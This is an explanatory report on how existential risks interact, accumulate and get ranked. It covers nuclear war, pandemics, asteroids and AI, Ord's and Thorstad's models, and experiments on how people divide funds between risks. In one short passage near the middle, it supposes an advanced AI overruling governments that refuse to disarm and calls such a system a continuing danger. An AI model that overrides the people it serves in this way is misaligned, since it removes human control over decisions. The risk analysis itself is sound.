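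Researchers disagree about how serious the sudden warming would be and how well people could manage it, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a paper on methods of reflecting sunlight. The point about weakened survivors does not depend on geoengineering. The Sociable quotes the RAND team as saying that a much-reduced population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

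### When one risk lowers another

AI might also help to prevent pandemics. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, noted that the two Claude models' skill in biology could support drug development, and Anthropic is opening Mythos 5's biological capabilities to vetted users with beneficial projects. On the government side, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises on preparing for advanced AI, which produced proposals for stronger biological surveillance and early warning.

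There is even less evidence on how much AI would help defenders than on how much it would help attackers, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the pandemic risk would be 3% without AI, and that AI adds one percentage point by helping attackers and removes 1.5 by helping defenders. The risk is then 2.5%. A list that sorts catastrophes by initiating cause would count the pandemics AI helped to start but leave out those it prevented, so a reader might wrongly conclude that AI had made pandemics more likely.

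Sometimes a protective measure is itself dangerous. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Baum gives the rule that the geoengineering scheme should go ahead only if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than the double catastrophe is. This rule assumes that the aim is to minimise catastrophic risk and that no better form of geoengineering exists.

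Asteroid deflection poses a similar problem. A nuclear explosion could push an asteroid off course, but keeping nuclear explosives for that purpose might make nuclear war or other violent conflict more likely. Baum (2019) weighs these effects in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. If non-nuclear methods are also available, nuclear explosives might be needed only for the largest or most imminent asteroids, so they would very rarely be of benefit. The effect on conflict is harder to judge because it depends on how governments behave. Baum thinks, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall.

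A small side effect could matter here, because Ord's estimate for nuclear war is a thousand times his estimate for asteroids and comets. Even if nuclear deflection removed the whole asteroid risk, increasing the nuclear risk by a thousandth would cancel the gain. Nobody can measure the risk of nuclear war that precisely, and a count of asteroids deflected would leave out the increase.

### Should lists of hazards be replaced?

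Some researchers think problems like these discredit the list itself. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the field's dominant approach partly for its "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", which they argue are out of step with good practice in disaster research and climate science. Beard and Torres identify a recent wave of work on existential risk that shares this concern and focuses on global systems. Baum's organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), also favours analysing risks as a system, and Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* calls studying them separately "a major mistake".

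Listing risks separately still has practical reasons behind it. Astronomers can track asteroids and virologists can study viruses, but few people are experts in how the two interact. The 2025 review *Extinction of the Human Species* covers the potential causes of extinction and reports experts' judgements of their likelihood where these exist. Nobody has made such judgements for most interactions. The number of interactions also grows quickly with the number of risks. Ord's eleven categories form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, and the order of events can matter as well.

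The disagreement is partly about emphasis. In *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, Baum (2021) complains of "an acute shortage of cross-cutting analysis" but accepts that work on individual risks is also necessary. A list of risks can address much of this criticism if it includes joint entries for the few interactions whose mechanism someone can describe, such as AI-assisted pandemics or a war that interrupts geoengineering. It works less well for a risk factor like great-power conflict, which affects nearly every entry. In that case, it is more useful to compare two versions of the whole list, one with the conflict and one without.

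## Why do older risks stay on the list, and what takes one off?

Nuclear war could happen in any year in which nuclear arsenals exist. It is a state risk, meaning a risk that lasts as long as a dangerous condition does. A transition risk comes from going through a one-time change, such as the first development of AI that is more capable than people. The distinction seems to originate in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risks "step risks".

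The accumulated danger from a state risk grows the longer people are exposed to it, which is a reason to end the condition early. The danger from a transition generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes, and postponing it could help or harm, depending on the case.

A new risk does not by itself end an old state risk. When a laboratory finishes the first AI system that could escape human control, the same nuclear-armed submarines will still be at sea. The chance of nuclear war changes only if the new technology affects the arsenals or the people who command them. A transition risk leaves the list once humanity has come through the change, but a state risk stays until the condition that causes it ends, so state risks tend to accumulate. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he expects new risks to arise "at an ever greater pace", because they stem from humanity's growing power.

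The labels fit some risks only roughly. The EA Forum entry treats natural risks as typically state risks and links human-made risks with transitions, but the risk of nuclear war is both human-made and ongoing. A single technology can also bring both kinds of risk. The first nuclear test was a transition that some feared might ignite the atmosphere, and it began a period in which governments own nuclear weapons. Advanced AI could also bring both. Even if humanity keeps control of the first very capable systems, people could misuse later ones in any year afterwards.

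### How small risks accumulate

Take Ord's figures of 0.1% for nuclear war and 10% for unaligned AI, and suppose that the first stays the same in every future century while the second describes a single transition. The chance of getting through n centuries without an existential nuclear war is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 90% when

n = ln 0.9 / ln 0.999 ≈ 105

At 0.1% per century, the total existential risk from nuclear war would take about 105 centuries to match that from the AI transition, and over much longer periods it would become far greater. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. At the same rate, humanity's chance of avoiding an existential nuclear war for that long would be about 1 in 22,000.

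Ord calls the solution existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a post on the EA Forum, collects the relevant passages from *The Precipice*. If humanity cut the total risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk kept falling by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks in all future centuries would sum to about 10%, even though the risk in each century would never reach zero.

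The starting level matters too. If the risk began at Ord's one in six for this century and fell at the same pace, humanity would have only about a 17% chance of surviving indefinitely. Ord therefore wants a large reduction soon, followed by a gradual decline. He thinks the decline may be easier than it sounds, because a good institution can lower the risk in many centuries at once and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

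According to the post, a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%. Ord's estimate for nuclear war works out to roughly 1 in 100,000 per year, which is a billion times higher.

This arithmetic assumes that the rate stays constant for 105 centuries, which is a strong assumption. People have farmed for about 100 centuries and lived in cities for about 50, while nuclear weapons have existed for just over 80 years. Even a small chance of nuclear weapons disappearing for good would greatly limit the accumulated risk. If that chance were 1% per century, the risk would level off at about 9% and never reach 10%. If it were 10% per century, the risk would level off at about 1%. The rate could also rise. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he could not rule out a future arms race that produced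 ten or a hundred times as many weapons, for example if governments feared losing most of them in a first strike.

### Can anyone uninvent a weapon?

Even if every government dismantled its warheads, people would still know how to build them. As Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

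Nuclear weapons are a grey ball in Bostrom's scheme because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government there might ban research in nuclear physics, but the secret would get out sooner or later, because scientists abroad would make the same discovery and students shut out of the field would guess why.

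But a danger can end even if the knowledge survives, and Bostrom describes several ways. People might find an affordable defence, although he says there may be no such defence against nuclear weapons. Technology might regress so far that nobody could build the weapon, but existing stockpiles could outlast the ability to make new ones. Governments might also prevent anyone from using the technology through much stronger policing and global governance.

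MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the knowledge needed to build a bomb can be lost because some of it is tacit, meaning practical skill that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers retire without training successors, the skill disappears with them, and a government that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it rather than copy it. Even a ban on nuclear tests might cause some of this loss.

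Their best evidence is the Soviet programme, which they describe in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support in copying it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

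The Soviet case also limits what the argument can prove. Citing the historian David Holloway, Bostrom writes that without spies the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two to build a bomb. That makes about six years in total, for a country devastated by war. Losing tacit knowledge might therefore give the world several years' warning before a disarmed country could rearm, which would be useful in a crisis but wouldn't make disarmament permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that weapons would be uninvented only in a "qualified" sense, and that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

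Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Governments would also have to dismantle the institutions and supplies behind the weapons, and people would have to change how they see the weapons.

The argument that a technology can be uninvented is weaker for dangers that people can store as files. Anyone who has a trained AI model can copy it exactly without learning how to build it. Viruses are an intermediate case because a genome is easy to copy, but making a virus from it takes laboratory skill. Nearly all the novices in the 2026 trial failed at the core tasks.

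### Nuclear war in 2026

Nuclear war remains a risk even though arsenals have shrunk. Nine states own about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. The two governments had already used the one extension its terms allowed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

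In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The clock is a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, and its setting is a panel's judgement, not a probability. The panel considers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons, so the setting doesn't measure nuclear risk alone.

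The superforecasters' median forecasts by 2100 were 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction by nuclear weapons. These imply a chance of about 1.9% that such a catastrophe would end in extinction. This is close to Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential, though his definition is broader than extinction and some of the forecasters may have read his book.

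Experts disagree about how dangerous the Cold War was. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on a dataset of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of war was always very low. A 50% chance of war, spread over the 42 years between the first Soviet bomb and the end of the Soviet Union, is about 1.6% per year. Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century is about 0.05% per year, roughly thirty times lower. Some of the gap exists because the first figure covers any nuclear war and Ord's covers only full-scale war, and some may reflect real changes since 1991.

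New technology may be increasing the risk of nuclear war. Bostrom notes that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing could undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. A government that could locate all of an enemy's launchers might hope to destroy them in a first strike, and the enemy might decide to fire before losing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also warn that destabilising developments in AI could make conflict between great powers more likely.

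### What takes a risk off the list

A risk may move down the list because people have reduced it, because they have learned that it was smaller than they thought, or because researchers have turned to something else. These reasons are easy to confuse, since a list of probabilities doesn't show why a figure changed.

With smallpox, people reduced the danger itself. A worldwide vaccination campaign stopped the virus from spreading, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, though it had not threatened humanity with extinction. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep stocks of the virus. Because countries have stopped routine vaccination, an escape would now reach a population with little immunity.

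Eradication ended the risk from naturally circulating smallpox but left a smaller risk of accident, theft or deliberate release. An accidental release is plausible. Wiblin and colleagues recount that foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a British research site in 2007 through a badly maintained pipe, and leaked again two weeks after the site got its licence back.

Asteroids moved down the list mainly because people learned more about them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that in an average century there is about a 1 in 1.5 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth. Astronomers think there are four such asteroids with orbits near the Earth's and that they have found them all. None will hit within the next century, so Ord puts the risk for that period at about a hundredth of the average. By 2020, astronomers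 had also found about 95% of the roughly 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across.

That reassurance covers only the next century and excludes comets. Ord says the raw probability of a hit by a comet at least 10 kilometres across is similar to that for an asteroid of the same size. Comets are also harder to detect and often faster, so they probably account for most of the remaining risk from the very largest objects. Finding a comet on a collision course might not help much, because no known method would deflect an object large enough to cause human extinction.

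Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war also fell while he was researching *The Precipice*, without any change in the arsenals. His main reason was that none of the scientists then working on nuclear winter suggested it could cause human extinction. He also found it hard to see why civilisation would collapse in places such as New Zealand. But scientists first proposed nuclear winter 38 years after the first bombs, and Ord worries that there are other effects nobody has discovered yet.

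Analysis has removed a few feared disasters from the list. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. But Bostrom notes that they also called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Hundreds of atmospheric nuclear explosions have since supplied the evidence. Their caution was justified, since physicists could get such calculations wrong. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

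When people feared that particle colliders might produce something that would destroy the Earth, physicists had more evidence from the start. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, and they are all still there.

Nanotechnology may have dropped off the list because people lost interest in it. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause human extinction. Ord's table, published twelve years later, does not list nanotechnology separately. The comparison is loose, because the estimates come from different people and use different categories. Still, no treaty removed the danger, and if new evidence had shown it to be smaller, that evidence should be easy to name.

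Attention can also mislead in the other direction. Supervolcanoes are less well known than asteroids and comets, but Ord estimates that they pose a hundred times the risk. He credits the asteroid surveys partly to luck, because a comet hit Jupiter, two popular films about asteroids and comets followed, and politicians from both American parties supported the work. He admits that supervolcanoes still seem "faintly ridiculous" to him, although he doesn't doubt the science.

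One way to decide whether a risk can come off the list is to ask what would have to happen for the danger to return. A smallpox epidemic would require someone to release a stored virus or make a new one. Nuclear war would only require governments to use weapons they already have, so it should stay on the list even if its estimated probability falls.

### Could advanced AI end the older risks?

AI might also end other risks, though *The Precipice* treats it mainly as a danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers AI far more capable than people, which could reduce most other risks if it were safe. Delaying its development would give researchers more time to make it safe but leave humanity exposed to the other risks for longer. Whether delay lowers the total risk therefore depends largely on how the risk from AI compares with all the others combined.

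By Ord's figures, the risks other than AI add up to about 9% over the century, or 0.9% per decade if spread evenly. If safe AI would end all of those risks, a ten-year delay in building it would be worthwhile only if the delay cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.2%.

The older risks contribute very little to that calculation. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all the natural risks together come to about 0.3% over the century, so a ten-year delay would add only 0.03 percentage points of risk from them. Nearly all the rest of the 9% comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen technologies and Ord's mixed category of other human-made risks. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on whether AI would protect humanity from newer dangers, some of which may grow during the delay.

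It also assumes that a safe and capable AI could end the older risks. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe nuclear disarmament as ultimately a political problem rather than a technical one, and governments already know how to take a warhead apart. AI might help to verify that nobody was cheating, or suggest terms that rivals could accept. But if governments still refused to give up their weapons, the AI would have to overrule them, and a system powerful enough to do that would itself be a continuing danger. Bostrom's proposals for stabilising a vulnerable world have a similar drawback. He argues that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to be ready for a technology that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people.

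The race to build such an AI could also increase the older risks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. If a government responded to the sabotage with force, a war could start before anyone had built an AI that could end the nuclear danger.

Humanity can also continue to make technological progress without building superintelligence. More limited AI systems could help develop vaccines or monitor arms agreements without taking over decisions from people. If they reduced some of the older risks, humanity would lose less by delaying superintelligence.

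## Does a large new risk lower the value of reducing an old one?

A large new risk makes reducing an old one less valuable, because preventing a nuclear catastrophe does little for the long-term future if AI later destroys humanity anyway. On Ord's figures, this lowers the value by only about a tenth. The effect would be large only if the new risk were much higher than he estimates.

If s₁, s₂, … sₙ are humanity's chances of escaping each of several independent risks, its overall chance of survival is, as before, their product:

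S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If someone raises s₁ by an amount x, the overall chance S rises by

x × s₂ × … × sₙ

The value of reducing one risk therefore depends on the chance of escaping all the others. Suppose the risk from nuclear war is 0.1%, as Ord estimates, and AI is the only other danger. If the AI risk is 10%, removing the nuclear risk raises the chance of survival from 89.91% to 90%, a gain of 0.09 percentage points. If the AI risk is 90%, the chance of survival rises from 9.99% to 10%, a gain of only 0.01 points. When the other risks in Ord's table are included, removing the nuclear risk would gain 0.091 points without AI risk and 0.082 points with it.

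A new independent risk lowers the value of removing every older risk by the same factor, so it doesn't change how they rank. On Ord's figures, removing the risk from engineered pandemics is worth about 34 times as much as removing the risk from nuclear war, whether or not AI risk is included. Learning about AI risk is therefore no reason to switch from working on nuclear war to working on pandemics, though it might be a reason to switch to AI, or to something that helps people sooner, such as reducing poverty.

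### Reductions that support each other

The same multiplication means that progress on one risk makes progress on another more valuable. With two independent 50% risks, humanity has a 25% chance of escaping both. Removing either risk alone raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the second risk then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points, twice what the same work would have gained if the first risk were still there.

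For two risks, if x₁ and x₂ are the improvements in the chances of escaping each, the total gain is

x₁s₂ + x₂s₁ + x₁x₂

The last term is the extra benefit of doing both. It is large when both improvements are large, as in the example, where it accounts for 25 of the 75 points. Removing both of Ord's two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics, would gain 13 points, but the extra benefit accounts for only a third of a point of that gain.

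People who work on AI risk and nuclear risk may compete for the same donations, but each group's success makes the other's more valuable. If AI researchers reduced AI risk from 90% to 10%, removing the nuclear risk would be worth nine times as much as before.

### Do people take the multiplication into account?

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked whether people allow for this when they divide money between risks. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%). The smaller increase helps more because it more than doubles the first chance, while the larger one only doubles the second.

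In the model, spending v dollars on a risk raises the chance of surviving it from s to s + av, so each dollar adds the same amount, a. The best plan spends first on the risk with the lowest ratio s/a, which is the amount of money needed to double the chance of surviving that risk. The ratio rises with spending, and when it reaches the ratio of the next risk, the plan divides further money equally between the two.

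Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one risk and a 60% chance of surviving another. Spending the whole budget on the first risk would add 40 percentage points to the first chance, and spending it all on the second would add 30 to the second. At those rates, doubling the first chance would take 1.25 budgets and doubling the second would take two. The best plan spends 87.5% of the money on the first risk and the rest on the second, which raises overall survival from 30% to 54.2%. An even split would raise it to 52.5%.

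In the first experiment, in November 2023, the researchers recruited Americans through an online platform and asked them to imagine running an organisation that works on existential risk. Each participant divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. Participants each received six problems from a set of 120 with randomly generated probabilities. The analysis covers the 783 people who finished and passed an attention check.

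Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. Their allocations averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness, while the best allocations averaged 0.83 (zero means one risk gets everything, and 1.10 means all three get the same). The paper appears to calculate this from the average allocation for each problem. If so, some of the evenness may come from the averaging, because people who each put everything on a different risk would appear, on average, to have spread their money.

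Participants gave more to the risks that money could reduce the most, but not enough to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a formula with one weight for each consideration. For participants' choices, the weights were 2.39 for how well a risk responded to money and 0.97 for the chance of survival. For the best choices, they were 2.98 and 3.63.

A second experiment, in January 2024, gave the same problems to new participants to test whether a clearer presentation would help. One group, of 797, saw how much the money would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the risk. Another group, of 492, also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which saved them the hardest part of the calculation. Neither change improved the allocations, and 59% of the people who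 saw the multiplying factor failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that they don't have to compare individual projects.

Elga and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers might choose differently from the general public, and that their assumption of constant returns is unrealistic because each extra dollar usually achieves less than the last. Their problems also involved much larger risks than those in Ord's table. In a related preprint, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants faced risks of 2.5%, 5% and 10% over 100 rounds and lost their accumulated bonus if they drew the "extinction" outcome. The preprint reports that they also misallocated money.

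### How much it matters when risks are small

When Elga posted the study on the EA Forum, a commenter pointed out that in one of its problems humanity starts with less than a 0.1% chance of survival. The commenter argued that if each risk is 10% or less, the gains from small reductions roughly add up, and one can largely ignore the multiplication.

Elga agreed that the effect is modest for small risks. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a one-point improvement on the first raises overall survival by 0.99 points, and a one-point improvement on the second raises it by 0.80. The first improvement is worth about 24% more. With chances of 90% and 99%, it is worth only 10% more. Elga added that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, where he says that multiplying the survival chances makes very little difference when all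 the risks are very close to zero.

On Ord's figures, reducing the AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 11% more than reducing a risk close to zero by one point. This would rarely change a decision, because nobody knows to within 11% what it costs to reduce either AI risk or nuclear risk. But for someone who puts the AI risk at 90%, a point off the AI risk is worth ten times as much as a point off the nuclear risk, so the difference matters a great deal.

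### When the danger returns every century

If humanity survives this century, it will face more risks in the next, so the chances of surviving each century multiply in the same way. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this to argue in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that, in most of the cases he models, people who think existential risk is very high should see less value in reducing it.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

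v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all the later ones. The gain is therefore

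fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence, because halving the higher risk removes more danger but protects a shorter expected future. If people instead reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, x, the gain is xv/r, which shrinks as r grows. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the recurring risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

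Someone working on nuclear war has to count every other danger, in this century and all later ones, as background risk. If the total risk is one in six per century, then in Thorstad's simplest model, removing the 0.1% nuclear risk that Ord estimates, for this century only, is worth about half a year of human existence. If the total risk were 1% per century, removing it would be worth about ten years.

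Thorstad also considers a future that improves with time. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when the recurring risk is 20%, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 times. Growth makes survival more valuable, but it also widens the gap between the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates, because the best centuries are the distant ones that a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to reach. If value doesn't grow, even cutting a recurring 20% risk by a tenth in every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

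### If the danger passes

All of this depends on the danger continuing. Ord, like the astronomer Carl Sagan before him, thinks humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk could fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the case for reducing existential risk, and includes it in his model. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and V is the value of the safer future that follows, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

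fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century's value. The second is the benefit of being more likely to reach safety, which can be enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human existence, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

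| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the dangerous period lasts only one century, the second part of the formula becomes fr × V, so cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth more when the risk is higher. Thinking that current risk is high then strengthens the case for acting, as most people would expect. So the disagreement is mainly about how long the danger will last and how far it will fall, rather than how high it is now.

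Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a large fall in existential risk and finds none convincing. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he says neither Sagan nor Ord explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. For example, greater unity between nations might lead governments to care about everyone rather than just their own citizens. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so this would make existential risk less than seven times as important to their governments as it is now.

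Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas pessimists mostly worry about new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but governments have little incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits other countries. The third reason is that people might settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but a hostile AI or a group with an engineered virus could probably reach a colony on Mars.

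Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because he thinks the question is too large for one paper. Anyone who sees AI as both the greatest danger and the most likely way to end that period will therefore find his argument incomplete. He also accepts that some work to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

### Does near-term AI make other work pointless?

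Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should try hard to improve it. The second will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity within a few years might think humanity is in the second person's position and conclude that work on nuclear war or pandemics is pointless.

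The risk of an AI catastrophe removes almost all the value of reducing nuclear risk only if that catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks are independent, the value of removing the nuclear risk falls by the probability of an AI catastrophe, so by half if that probability is 50% and by 99% if it is 99%. Ord puts that probability at 10%. The median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was also 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, but for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which need not be existential.

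The argument also has an optimistic version. If AI goes well, it might end the nuclear danger, and work on nuclear war would then matter only until that happened. Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, 0.1% per century, is about 0.01% per decade if the risk is evenly spread. The table shows how many percentage points removing the nuclear risk would add to humanity's chance of surviving this century.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Safe AI leaves the nuclear danger in place | Safe AI ends the nuclear danger after ten years |
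|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With Ord's 10% for AI, the chance of an AI catastrophe lowers the value of nuclear work by only a tenth, while the assumption that safe AI will soon end the nuclear danger removes nine-tenths of what remains. The case for abandoning nuclear work therefore depends more on what safe AI could achieve than on the danger from unsafe AI. Unless the AI risk is high, safe AI would have to end the nuclear danger within about a year to lower the value of nuclear work by 99%. Nuclear work also keeps much of its value if governments might hold on to their weapons whatever AI makes possible. If the chance of that is even and the AI risk is 10%, the gain from nuclear work is about 0.05 points.

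Timing also affects which projects are worth starting. A disarmament campaign that needs twenty years may achieve nothing if AI transforms the world in ten, while a better system for identifying false alarms could help almost immediately.

Uncertainty about AI is a reason to keep working on other risks. Suppose someone thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If safe AI would leave the nuclear danger in place, removing the nuclear risk is worth 0.05 points on average. Nine-tenths of that value comes from the possibility that the AI risk is 10%, because humanity would then probably survive AI and benefit.

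This calculation assumes that doubts about AI are unrelated to doubts about nuclear war. In a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter suggested that some doubts, such as whether humanity could recover from a collapse, affect many risks at once. Jonas, who had written a post on comparing causes, said that uncertainty about AI and uncertainty about pandemics are probably unrelated. If the commenter is right, reducing nuclear risk could be worth much less. Suppose civilisation is either robust, with a 10% AI risk and no existential risk from nuclear war, or fragile, with a 90% AI risk and a 0.2% nuclear risk. If both are equally likely, the average nuclear risk is still 0.1%, but removing it lowers total existential risk by only 0.01 percentage points, because the nuclear danger exists only where AI would probably destroy humanity anyway.

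None of these figures includes deaths from a nuclear war that humanity eventually recovers from. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, or about 0.5% per decade. If such a war would kill a billion people, preventing it for the next ten years would save five million lives on average. Those people would gain only a few years if an AI catastrophe followed, but on Ord's figures such a catastrophe probably won't happen.

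Work on nuclear war may also reduce the risk from AI. Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's estimate that wars between great powers effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. That is over ten times his estimate for nuclear war, so most of the risk presumably comes from other risks that such wars raise, including AI. Diplomats who prevented such a war would also reduce AI risk, and that part of their work becomes more important as AI becomes more dangerous.

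## What goes wrong when risks are ranked and tackled from the top?

Governments that compare disasters rarely calculate the chance of avoiding all of them. Officials usually score each risk for likelihood and impact, plot the scores on a grid called a risk matrix, and sort the risks into a list. Anyone who works down this list from the top can choose badly even if every score is fair.

### How official rankings are made

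The method varies considerably across three recent assessments: the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* and RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024).

| | UK Government | World Economic Forum | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Likelihood and impact of 95 risks, each from 1 to 5 | Severity of 33 risks, from 1 to 7 | Likelihood and consequences of six hazards, where feasible |
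| Period | Five years, or two for malicious acts | Two years and ten years | The present, and likely change over the next decade |
| Total risk | None | None | A direction, but no figure |
| Extreme outcomes | Left out if highly unlikely | Absorbed into an average score | The main subject |

For each entry in the UK register, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and the impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, such as human welfare and the economy. The two risks ranked worst are a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a failure of the drinking-water supply. Both have a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and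 a catastrophic impact. If they are independent, the chance of at least one happening in that period is between 10% and 44%, so the total is imprecise even for the top two entries.

AI has no separate entry on that grid. The UK Government classes it as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually, and assesses it by a different method in its *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 such risks.

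The World Economic Forum ranks risks by survey. In August and September 2025 it asked about 1,300 people from business, government, universities and elsewhere to score the severity of each risk, and averaged their scores. For the next two years, inflation ranked 21st, a joint category of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards ranked 28th, and AI ranked 30th. Over ten years, AI rose to 5th and the weapons category to 20th, while inflation fell to 31st.

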